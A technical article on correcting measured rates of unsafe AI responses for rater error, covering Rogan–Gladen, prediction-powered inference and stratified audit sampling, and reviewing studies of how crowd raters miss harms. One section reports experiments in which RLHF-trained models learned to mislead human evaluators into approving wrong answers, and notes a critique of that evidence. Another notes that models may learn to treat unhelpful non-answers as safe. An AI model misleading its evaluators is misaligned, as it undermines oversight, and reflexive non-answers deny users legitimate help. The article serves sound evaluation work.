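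A small validation sample can therefore make the correction unreliable. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects the results of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. An earlier study had tried the test on 32 people without HIV, and one had tested positive. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. With no false positives among those 32 people, the corrected estimate would have been at least 5.3%, and with two it would have been negative.

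The formula can also give impossible results. If raters with a 4% false-alarm rate flagged only 3% of a new batch, the corrected share would be −1.5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. This is reasonable when the flagged share could have fallen below the false-alarm rate by chance, but a large shortfall suggests that the error rates do not apply to the new batch.

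Any errors in the gold labels also carry over into the corrected totals. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, used an AI model to sort posts by purpose, and the model labeled 23.3% of them educational. Correction with the agreed gold labels lowered this to 19.5%. Using the first annotator's labels as gold would have given 12.7%, and using the second's would have given 24.0%.

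### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct the total avoids error rates altogether. The true average of any label equals the raters' average plus the average difference between gold and rater:

average gold = average rater + average (gold − rater)

The developer knows the first term on the right for all 100,000 responses and can estimate the second from the audit. If unsafe counts as 1 and safe as 0, the difference is +1 for each of the 15 misses, −1 for each of the 38 false alarms, and 0 for the other 947 audited responses. The average difference is −23/1,000, or −2.3 percentage points. Adding that to the reported 7.3% gives an estimate of 5.0%.

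This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It involves no division by a small number, and it works for ratings on a scale as well as for yes-or-no labels. A refinement called PPI++ lets the developer decide how far to rely on the raters:

estimate = gold average in the audit + λ × (rater average overall − rater average in the audit)

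Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the raters' judgments. In the running example, the best value is about 0.46. A flagged response is 46 percentage points more likely to be unsafe than a passed one (48% against 1.6%), so an audit that happens to include one flagged response too many will include, on average, about 0.46 too many unsafe ones.

All the methods give 5% here, because the sample mirrors the full set. They differ in how far a typical random sample would throw them off:

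| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the audit | ±2.1 points |
| PPI | ±1.4 points |
| Gold labels in the audit, ignoring the raters | ±1.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.1 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the raters' 100,000 judgments and using the gold labels alone. PPI also does very slightly worse, because the audit contains more rater errors (53) than unsafe responses (50), so the differences between rater and gold labels vary more than the gold labels do. Only PPI++ benefits from the raters' judgments, which help it about as much as 430 extra gold labels would.

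### What the comparisons of these methods found

Researchers have recently compared these methods for AI judges, language models that grade responses in place of people. In their studies, the AI judge is the rater and human labels serve as the gold standard.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI never has higher variance than Rogan–Gladen. They also proved that PPI++ with the best λ does as well as any standard estimator can. The proofs assume that the audited items are a random sample of the items in question. The team then tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two AI models. They took human choices for a random tenth of the 414 to 494 contests between each pair of models, used an AI judge's choices for the rest, and estimated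 how often people preferred the first model. The uncorrected estimate was badly biased in several cases. The 90% intervals from PPI++ averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

An interval 90 points wide is almost useless, but these judges were poor. Most had a Youden's J between 0.14 and 0.46, compared with 0.66 for the raters in the running example, and the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate grows with 1/J². With better judges, the ranking stays the same and the gaps shrink.

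Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, favor the Rogan–Gladen estimator and provide a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the error rates and the reported share. The interval Rogan and Gladen originally proposed relies on a normal approximation and, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, performs poorly. In simulations with 200 audited items, the interval from Lee and colleagues contained the true share close to 95% of the time. By their formula, for the corrected estimate to beat using the gold labels alone, raters who are equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses would have to be right about 85% of the time if half the responses were unsafe, and about 96% of the time if 5% were.

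A third approach fits the prevalence and both error rates together. The developer writes down the probability of everything observed and finds the values that make it highest. Up to a constant, the logarithm of that probability in the running example is:

35 log[π(1 − m)] + 15 log[πm] + 38 log[(1 − π)f] + 912 log[(1 − π)(1 − f)] + 7,227 log R + 91,773 log(1 − R)

The first four terms come from the audit. The last two, where R is again π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f, come from the 99,000 responses that experts did not check. Chen and colleagues showed that this *maximum-likelihood* estimate is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

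With few gold labels, the fitted error rates can drift to implausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by confining each rate to a range calculated from the audit. The default range is a 75% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 75% probability, given the audit counts and no prior preference for any value. In the running example, this would keep the miss rate between about 24% and 38%, and the false-alarm rate between about 3.4% and 4.8%. The ranges are wider when the audit is smaller.

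This accepts a little bias in exchange for less random variation. On a set of toxic comments and on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Fitting separate error rates for items on which the judge was more or less confident lowered it by up to about 30% when gold labels were scarce. The gains are modest, and the theory behind them covers only fixed values for the error rates. If those values are wrong, the bias remains however much data the developer collects, so the unconstrained fit eventually has the lower error.

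### When prevalence changes

Rogan–Gladen has one advantage that matters a great deal in practice. Suppose the next batch of 100,000 responses is 10% unsafe, that the raters' error rates are unchanged, and that the developer has no new audit. The raters report 10.6%. Corrections based on the old audit give:

| Method | Estimate (truth: 10%) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 10.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.0% |
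| PPI | 8.3% |
| PPI++ | 6.5% |

PPI subtracts the old batch's average difference of 2.3 points, but the difference in the new batch is only 0.6 points. PPI++ does worse because it relies on the old batch's prevalence and share of correct flags, and that share has risen from 48% to 66% in the new batch. Both corrected figures are further from the truth than the raw report. Rogan–Gladen uses only the rates at which raters err on safe and on unsafe responses, and these have stayed the same.

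Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept the true share of correct answers at 50% in the items of interest and varied it from 25% to 75% in the audited ones. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. The two groups' recommendations differ mainly because they assume different situations. A developer who can audit a random sample of the current batch should use PPI++ or maximum likelihood, while one who has to reuse an old audit after prevalence has changed should use Rogan–Gladen, provided the error rates have held steady.

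### From AI judges to human raters

The algebra and the proofs concern reported and gold labels, and they hold whether a person or a machine produced the reported labels. The ranking of the methods on a fresh random audit therefore also applies to human raters checked by experts, but the interval widths do not, because they depend on how accurate the judges were.

Rogan–Gladen's advantage when prevalence changes carries over less well to human raters. Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates stay the same from one batch to the next, which is plausible for the same AI model with the same instructions. But people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists have documented this effect in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed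 experiments in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

If the raters in the running example behaved this way, their miss rate might fall to 25% and their false-alarm rate might rise to 6% as prevalence doubled to 10%. They would report 12.9%, and Rogan–Gladen with the old rates would turn that into 13.5%. The correction would exaggerate a fall in prevalence in the same way as it exaggerates this rise. The students knew how common cancerous cells were in each block and weren't professional raters, so the size of the effect could be quite different in safety work, but a developer shouldn't assume it is zero.

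Control items can also change raters' error rates. In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous images at 20% among the unlabeled images and varied it only among the images on which people received feedback. When 50% of the feedback images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabeled images but raised more false alarms. A developer who adds many unsafe control items to raters' queues may therefore change the error rates those items are meant to measure.

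Reusing error rates is also risky when the responses come from different AI models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two AI judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second. Rogan–Gladen, with one set of error rates for both models, estimated that the first model was 33 points less accurate using one judge's grades and 22 points less accurate using the other's. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading the first model's answers, and the correction magnified the mismatch by a factor of 1/J. PPI++, with a separate audit for each model, correctly favored the first model but estimated its lead at about 14 points.

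Human raters could produce the same kind of reversal. Suppose two chatbots each give unsafe responses 5% of the time, but the second's are harder to spot, so raters miss 30% of the first chatbot's unsafe responses and 50% of the second's. If raters also wrongly flag 4% of each chatbot's safe responses, they report unsafe rates of 7.3% for the first and 6.3% for the second. Correcting both rates with the first chatbot's error rates gives 5.0% and 3.5%, so the second chatbot looks safer than it is, and the correction has widened the gap from 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points.

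Separate audits fix the bias but leave more uncertainty, because the difference between two corrected figures combines the errors in both. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction separately to two experimental conditions and allowed for uncertainty in all the rates. The interval for the difference included zero, so the result could not support a headline finding.

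Unlike a single AI judge, a pool of human raters also has members with different error rates. This does no harm if experts sample at random from all the judgments in a batch and want the average rates for that batch. It matters if they audit many judgments from each of a few raters, or want to predict how other raters will do. Fifty unsafe responses judged by only five raters give little information about the rest of the pool, and the exact interval would be too narrow. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole raters instead of single judgments. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had many comparisons from each of 82 scientific papers, and similarly resampled whole papers 10,000 times.

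## What expert checks have found about safety judgments

The 30% miss rate and 4% false-alarm rate in the running example are invented, but real raters also tend to miss problems more than they raise false alarms. Researchers have found this by comparing people's judgments with those of experts or with known correct answers. How often raters miss problems depends heavily on the material, and several published figures that look like error rates measure something else.

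### A crowd of 104 and a panel of experts

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, compared a large crowd of raters with experts on 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each of 123 raters in the United States judged the chatbot's last response in all 350 conversations. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

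Each rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches. A "yes" to any question counted as a rating of unsafe. For the gold labels, an in-house trust and safety expert labeled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label.

The gold label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations (about 105), the gold label was unsafe but the majority voted safe. In the other 4% (about 14), the reverse was true.

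These are shares of all 350 conversations, so they aren't miss and false-alarm rates. The miss rate is 105 divided by the number of conversations with a gold label of unsafe. At least 14 conversations had a gold label of safe, so at most 336 had a gold label of unsafe, and the majority's miss rate is at least 31%. Overall, the majority undercounted unsafe conversations by 105 − 14 = 91, or 26 percentage points, which is the amount prediction-powered inference would add back.

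A vote this large removes almost all careless mistakes. If 104 raters each missed 30% of unsafe conversations independently, the majority would miss fewer than one in 10,000. Nearly all of the 105 must therefore be conversations that most raters were inclined to judge safe, and hiring another hundred similar raters would not have helped. Carelessness would probably have pushed the result toward "unsafe", since a rater who answered the 16 questions at random would almost always have said "yes" to at least one.

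The experts who made the gold labels also define the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations, so their labels reflect an official standard. Aroyo and colleagues built the dataset to study how views of safety differ between groups of people. They call the crowd's labels "platinum" and avoid assuming that a difference between groups is a bias to remove. A developer enforcing the official standard would count 105 misses, while one trying to learn what the public considers unsafe might count none. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design takes more work.

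The 26-point undercount is also specific to this set of conversations, which the researchers sampled evenly from those labeled safe and unsafe. In ordinary use, where unsafe responses are usually much rarer, the same raters might well overcount them. The study is therefore better evidence that raters pass responses experts would flag than of how often they do so.

### How closely workers match researchers

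*BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger labeling effort, in which about 70 full-time workers judged whether an AI model's answers to provocative questions were safe. The dataset covers 333,963 question-and-answer pairs. Researchers at Peking University re-checked at least 10% of the labels in each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked.

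During the first two weeks, agreement was between 60% and 70%, and the researchers rejected every batch. Agreement took two months to reach 88% to 92%. Yet all the workers had passed an entry test that required them to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. A developer relying on the test alone would have badly overestimated the quality of the early work.

Ji and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to their own definition of "harmless". Workers and researchers differed, for example, on whether an incorrect answer was also harmful and on how a chatbot should discuss gun control. When the researchers replaced the single judgment with 14 simpler questions, one for each kind of harm, agreement rose by about 15%. Practice and near-daily discussions between the two teams probably also helped. Many of the early "errors" therefore came from the definition, and replacing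 the workers wouldn't have fixed them.

A 90% agreement rate doesn't show whether the remaining errors are mostly misses or mostly false alarms. The final labels mark about 55% of the pairs as unsafe. If one label in ten is wrong, the errors could all be misses, which would make the miss rate 15%, or all false alarms, which would make the false-alarm rate 18%. A developer using the data to train a safety filter would want to know which case is closer to the truth, and the researchers could find out by counting the two kinds of disagreement separately when they check a batch.

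The workers also agreed with one another on the safety label 81.7% of the time. This is close to what one would expect if each worker matched the researchers 90% of the time and the workers' errors were independent:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

If workers tended to make the same errors, they would agree with each other more often than this. The figures suggest, then, that a majority vote among these workers would remove much of the error, by the researchers' standard. The close match may be partly luck, because the 90% comes from checks on batches and the 81.7% from the whole dataset. In DICES, by contrast, a vote of 104 people still left a third of the conversations in dispute.

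Agreement also depends on which model wrote the answers. In a separate test, Ji and colleagues gave 140 provocative prompts to four AI models. People, GPT-4 and a classifier the team had trained then judged the answers. The three disagreed more about the two models that gave more unsafe answers. Agreement measured on a model that gives mostly safe answers will therefore be misleadingly high, because most of those answers are easy to call safe.

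### When the less harmful response is still harmful

An audit of another well-known dataset produced a figure that is easy to misread. Anthropic released the Helpful and Harmless dataset for training models on human preferences. For the "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to draw harmful responses from a model, and then marked which of two responses was more harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the responses that workers had chosen as the less harmful of the two, and sorted them into three groups:

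| Category | Share | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request or insults a group of people |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Is nonsense, repeats the question or fails to understand it |
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses, or explains why the request is harmful |

The workers judged only that these responses were less harmful than the alternatives, so the 43.7% is not a miss rate. In one pair, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. One response suggests choosing a different homeless person, and the other suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. Both are harmful, so a worker who picks the milder one has done the task correctly. The error comes later, if a developer treats the chosen response as harmless.

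Chehbouni and colleagues examined what a model could learn from the responses workers chose. Nearly half of these were failures to answer, so a model trained on them might learn that failing to understand a question is a good way to be safe. Measuring how often the workers were wrong would require an auditor to judge both responses in each pair and count how often the worker chose the worse one.

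The auditors' own labels were not very consistent. When they labeled 400 of the conversations a second time, the two labels differed on roughly three conversations in ten (Cohen's kappa was 0.50). The totals hardly changed, though. For example, the number of harmful responses was 162 in one round and 170 in the other. Because the disagreements largely cancelled out, the 43.7% is a fairly stable estimate for the whole dataset, but a single label from this audit would be a poor standard for judging a single worker.

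### Bugs that reviewers did not find

In all three datasets, a rater could reasonably argue that the experts used the wrong standard. This objection is much weaker when the rater is looking for a flaw that someone deliberately inserted. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), from OpenAI, compared how often human contractors and AI models noticed bugs inserted into computer code.

The contractors belonged to the group whose judgments OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and they spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. But ChatGPT, given suitable instructions, and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize code, each caught many more of the inserted bugs. After reading the human reviews, the researchers gave three main reasons, starting with the most important. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge that the code required, and the tasks were hard.

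The result counts only missed bugs, not false alarms. A reviewer who lists 20 possible problems will usually catch more planted bugs than one who lists three, even if most of the 20 are imaginary. The contractors scored lower mainly because their reviews were shorter, so some of the gap may reflect how readily each reviewer reported problems rather than how well each could tell good code from bad.

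The researchers say that these contractors do not represent the best that people can do. But the people who produce training data are the right people to test when estimating its errors. The main doubt, as with any planted flaw, is whether the inserted bugs resemble the ones models make on their own.

### Research that increases confidence in wrong answers

The contractors overlooked flaws, but people can also examine an answer at some length and become more convinced of something false. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, one of which experts had confirmed was right.

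For each question, participants went through these steps:

1. They stated how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct most of the time but not always.
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
5. They gave their final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received research advice written by GPT-4 for checking that particular answer.

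GPT-4 was right on 36 of the questions and wrong on 12. After reading its answer, participants became more confident in it, and after their research they became more confident still. This happened even on the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, although their confidence rose less on those. In the end, participants were no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer without checking:

| Method | Correct answers |
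|---|---|
| Accept every GPT-4 answer | 75% |
| Research online | 74% |
| Research online with GPT-4's advice | 73% |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Recchia and colleagues also asked experts to assess the advice for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong. The experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

Participants' explanations show how research could mislead them. When they found no evidence against GPT-4's answer, many took that as support for it. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." In these fields, a non-expert could easily search for 20 minutes without finding the one rule or exception that mattered.

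The accuracy figures alone would not have shown this bias. A rater who accepts every answer can have high accuracy without catching any errors, as can a rater who calls every response safe.

Accuracy becomes more misleading as models improve. If a model is right 98% of the time, someone who accepts all its answers will also be right 98% of the time while catching none of its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suspect that a similar strategy explains part of a well-known 2022 experiment, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. They reanalyzed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot were more often right, as one would expect if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer on the rest. This strategy is a sensible way to score well, but people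 using it don't check the answers they accept.

The researchers caution that the bias may be weaker when experts do the judging or when answers are easier to check. They tested only simple forms of help and two-option questions. The results are most relevant to raters who must judge medical, legal or technical claims beyond their own knowledge. They are less relevant to a rater deciding whether a response contains a threat, who doesn't need to rely on the model's claims.

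### Does training on approval make people err more?

A model trained to win human approval may learn to produce the kinds of wrong answers that people approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments on this. People judged whether a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback were correct, and the researchers compared their judgments with the known truth.

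| Task | Evaluators' error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, with a reward model made for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, with a general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the training, evaluators approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were not necessarily more correct. The evaluators wrongly approved a much larger share of incorrect outputs than before. On the question-answering task, they were also certain of more of these mistakes. Their error rate was 58.5%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

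These figures are much less reliable than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code for the training setup. They say the bugs made the setup unrealistic and made it very easy for a model to earn a high reward without doing the task. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a post with the same title, they say they do not dispute the general idea that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

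The criticism concerns how the models were trained. The evaluators may have made all those mistakes, but ordinary training might not produce the kind of outputs they judged, so the increases in the table are a poor guide to what it does. The experiments are still a reason to repeat an audit after each major round of training, because the new version's outputs may be harder or easier to judge.

### Raters who contradict themselves

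Checking whether raters contradict themselves can be a way to look for bad raters without expensive gold labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked two datasets of human ratings for such contradictions. In one, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. The same person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to another request for essentially the same thing.

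The less consistent raters were more lenient. Those with above-median inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the others, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts.

This fits the pattern in DICES, where the crowd was more lenient than the experts. But Ghafouri and colleagues had no gold labels, so their results can't show whether removing inconsistent raters made the verdicts more or less accurate. They also leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model. Some of the correlation may also come from the scale. A person who gives nearly every prompt a score between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, whether or not those scores are right.

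A consistent rater can be less accurate than an inconsistent one. Suppose two raters judge the 5,000 unsafe responses in the running example, of which 3,000 are blatant and 2,000 are disguised. Both flag all the blatant ones. The first misses all the disguised ones, while the second is unsure about them and flags half at random.

| | Miss rate | Same answer when shown an unsafe response twice |
|---|---|---|
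| First rater | 40% | 100% |
| Second rater | 20% | 80% |

A developer who kept only the more consistent rater would double the miss rate. That rater's errors are also harder to correct, because asking again gives the same wrong answer. Several raters like the less consistent one would disagree about the disguised responses, and the developer could send those to an expert.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that people can understand a word such as "helpful" differently and each apply their own meaning consistently. In safety work, a rater who takes "harmful" to mean "rude" might consistently rate polite instructions for committing a crime as harmless. Repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding, but comparing the rater's answers with gold labels would.

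Inconsistency is still worth measuring, because a person who gives the same request both 0 and 100 must be wrong at least once under any single policy. It can also reveal problems that other checks miss, since the inconsistencies remained among raters who had passed attention checks, and the researchers could not predict them from raters' demographic, ideological or psychological traits. A developer could combine the two methods by removing the inconsistent raters, listing the items whose majority verdict flips, and having experts label a random sample of those items. A small audit would be enough to tell whether the filter makes the final labels better or worse, because those are the only labels it changes.

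## How many audits are needed and where to spend them

The number of responses that experts must check depends on how precise the estimate has to be and how rare unsafe responses are. When unsafe responses are rare, experts can need to check many times more responses. A developer can avoid much of this extra checking by having experts check some groups of responses at a higher rate than others.

### The sample-size formula

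If experts check n items to estimate a rate p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Writing d for the margin the developer wants and solving for n gives:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For the miss rate, n counts only truly unsafe items. The developer has to guess p in advance, and 50% is the cautious guess because it gives the largest n.

| Expected miss rate | Unsafe items for ±10 points | For ±5 points | For ±2 points |
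|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 139 | 865 |
| 30% | 81 | 323 | 2,017 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 2,401 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, which works badly for rates near 0 or 1, so Klie and colleagues recommend finding n from the exact interval instead. They calculate that for a batch of 1,000 labels with 5% wrong, 100 checks give a margin of error of about 4 points and 200 checks give 2.75 points. With a 4-point margin, it is hard to tell a good batch from a poor one. They found only a few annotation projects that reported an error rate, and none of these gave a margin of error.

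### Why rarity is expensive

Under random sampling, the total number of checks is the figure in the table above divided by the prevalence. For a miss rate of 30%:

| Prevalence | Random checks for ±10 points | For ±5 points | For ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 162 | 646 | 4,034 |
| 5% | 1,620 | 6,460 | 40,340 |
| 1% | 8,100 | 32,300 | 201,700 |

The last figure is larger than the whole batch of 100,000 in the running example. The formula treats the batch as a sample from an unlimited stream of responses, which is appropriate if the developer wants to predict how the raters will do in future. To estimate the error rate in this batch alone, the developer can replace n with the smaller n / (1 + n/N), where N is the number of unsafe responses in the batch. At 5% prevalence, a margin of 2 points then requires about 28,700 checks instead of 40,340.

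Social media platforms face the same problem under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires them to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that platforms should report recall, which is 1 minus the miss rate. Their example is a keyword filter that correctly classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million comments but removed only a third of the toxic ones.

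To estimate recall, people have to look for violations among the posts that the system left up, where violations may be as rare as 1 in 1,000. Estimating a share that small to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 random checks:

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p)/p = 96 × 999 ≈ 96,000

### Dividing 1,000 audits between groups

Suppose the developer in the running example can do 1,000 audits. A random sample of that size would contain about 50 unsafe responses, so the standard error of the miss rate would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error would be about 13 points.

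Splitting the audits equally between flagged and passed responses looks like an improvement, since it turns up about 248 unsafe responses instead of 50. In fact it is worse. Let group h contain N_h responses, of which a share p_h is unsafe, and let experts audit n_h of them. The estimated number of unsafe responses in the group then has this variance:

V_h = N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

With 500 audits in each group, V is about 274,000 for the passed responses and 26,600 for the flagged ones. One extra estimated miss raises the miss rate by (1 − m)/5,000, and one extra estimated catch lowers it by m/5,000. Therefore:

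Variance of the miss rate = [(1 − m)² × V(passed) + m² × V(flagged)] / 5,000²

= (0.49 × 274,000 + 0.09 × 26,600) / 25,000,000 = 0.0055

The square root is 7.4 percentage points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the passed responses, where experts find only about 8 misses.

Now suppose a classifier picks out 5,000 of the passed responses as suspicious, and these hold 1,200 of the 1,500 misses. The developer audits 400 of them, 400 of the other passed responses and 200 flagged ones:

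| Group | Responses | Truly unsafe | Audits | Unsafe responses experts should find | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7,300 | 3,500 | 200 | 96 | 66,500 |
| Passed, suspicious | 5,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 96 | 11,400 |
| Passed, other | 87,700 | 300 | 400 | 1.4 | 65,600 |

The variance is (0.49 × 77,000 + 0.09 × 66,500) / 25,000,000 = 0.00175, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points. A random sample would need about 2,400 audits to reach the same standard error.

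This is called *stratified sampling*, and the groups are strata. As Wei and colleagues point out, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people supply the labels and each group counts according to its true size. In their simulations, the best stratified designs needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. This excludes the 100,000 labeled comments they used to train the classifier.

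Statisticians who survey people with rare diseases have long used the same method. Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, calculated how much it helps when 5% of a population has a rare trait and a surveyor can identify a group in which 40% have it. If the group contains 40% of the people with the trait, the best stratified design lowers the variance of the estimated prevalence by 11%. If it contains 80% of them, the variance falls by 39%. A classifier used for an audit should therefore catch most of the misses, even if it also flags many safe responses.

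### The best split

The 400, 400 and 200 were a reasonable guess. To find the best split, consider moving one audit from one group to another. An extra audit in group h reduces the variance of the miss rate by roughly a_h² N_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h², where a_h is 1 − m for passed responses and m for flagged ones. (The division by 5,000² is the same for every group, so it drops out.) As long as this reduction is larger in one group than in another, moving an audit there helps. At the best split the reductions are equal, which means that:

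n_h is proportional to a_h × N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h))

This is *Neyman allocation*. Large groups get more audits, and so do groups where the answer is less predictable. In the running example:

| Group | a × N × √(p(1 − p)) | Share of the total | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.3 × 7,300 × 0.500 = 1,094 | 17.7% | 177 |
| Passed, suspicious | 0.7 × 5,000 × 0.427 = 1,495 | 24.2% | 242 |
| Passed, other | 0.7 × 87,700 × 0.058 = 3,584 | 58.1% | 581 |

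The standard error falls to 3.9 points. A random sample would need about 2,750 audits to match that. Most of the gain comes from the classifier, since the best split without it (118 flagged and 882 passed responses) has a standard error of 5.9 points.

More than half of the audits go to a group in which only 3 responses in 1,000 are unsafe, but this group contains a fifth of all the misses. If the experts skipped it, the developer would estimate the miss rate as 1,200/4,700, or 26%, however many other responses the experts audited.

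Even with 581 audits, experts should expect to find only about two misses in this group, and there is a 14% chance that they will find none. If they find none, the usual formula would report no uncertainty for the group, even though up to 3/581 of these responses, or about 450, could still be unsafe. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* describes this problem in medicine and gives an example from heart disease in which doctors had confirmed the diagnosis for only 97 of 6,745 patients with negative tests. It recommends planning the study so that a large enough random sample of these patients gets the definitive test.

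The best split also depends on what the developer wants to estimate. For prevalence, a miss and a catch count equally, so a_h is the same for every group and the flagged responses get 334 audits instead of 177. If labels in some groups take experts longer, the developer should also divide each group's figure by the square root of the expert time per label.

### Learning the split from a pilot

Neyman allocation requires knowing the share of unsafe responses in each group, which is part of what the audit is meant to measure. Two simple defaults don't require these shares, but either can perform badly.

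Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of an AI model's answers to 8,000 exam questions, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 audits, dividing them equally among the groups gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Dividing them in proportion to group size gave 2.46, almost as good as the 2.41 from Neyman allocation. Simple random sampling would have given about 2.8. The equal split did worse than using no groups because the model was highly confident in most of its answers, so an equal split put too many audits in the small groups.

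In the running example the ranking is reversed. An equal split of audits among the three groups gives a standard error of 4.4 points. A proportional split gives 5.5, because it assigns only 50 audits to the suspicious responses.

A pilot audit is safer than either default. Experts label a few items from each group, and the developer uses the results to divide the remaining audits. Wei and colleagues found that this worked better than an equal split, although the pilot used up too many labels when there were too many groups. They add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to each group's pilot results, because otherwise a group with no violations in the pilot would get no further audits.

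Lee and colleagues make the same adjustment in a pilot for the Rogan–Gladen correction, where the groups are the two true labels. Choi and colleagues' formula for this case gives a best mix of about eight safe responses for each unsafe one when correcting the prevalence in the running example, because the correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Neither calculation includes the work of finding the unsafe responses.

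A developer can also update the split repeatedly as labels arrive. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) treats this as a trade-off between exploring too little, which leaves the group variances uncertain, and exploring too much, which amounts to sampling every group evenly. Medical researchers use a similar approach to validate health records. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* describes designs in which a first wave of checks determines where to direct later ones.

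When two raters have judged every item, the items they disagree on can form a group without any classifier. *AB/BA analysis* (2022) did this with two models that detect spoken keywords. Neyman allocation assigned 17% of the labels to recordings on which the models disagreed, and measuring the false-positive rate took about 24% fewer labels than with random sampling.

### Buying cheap judgments or expert ones

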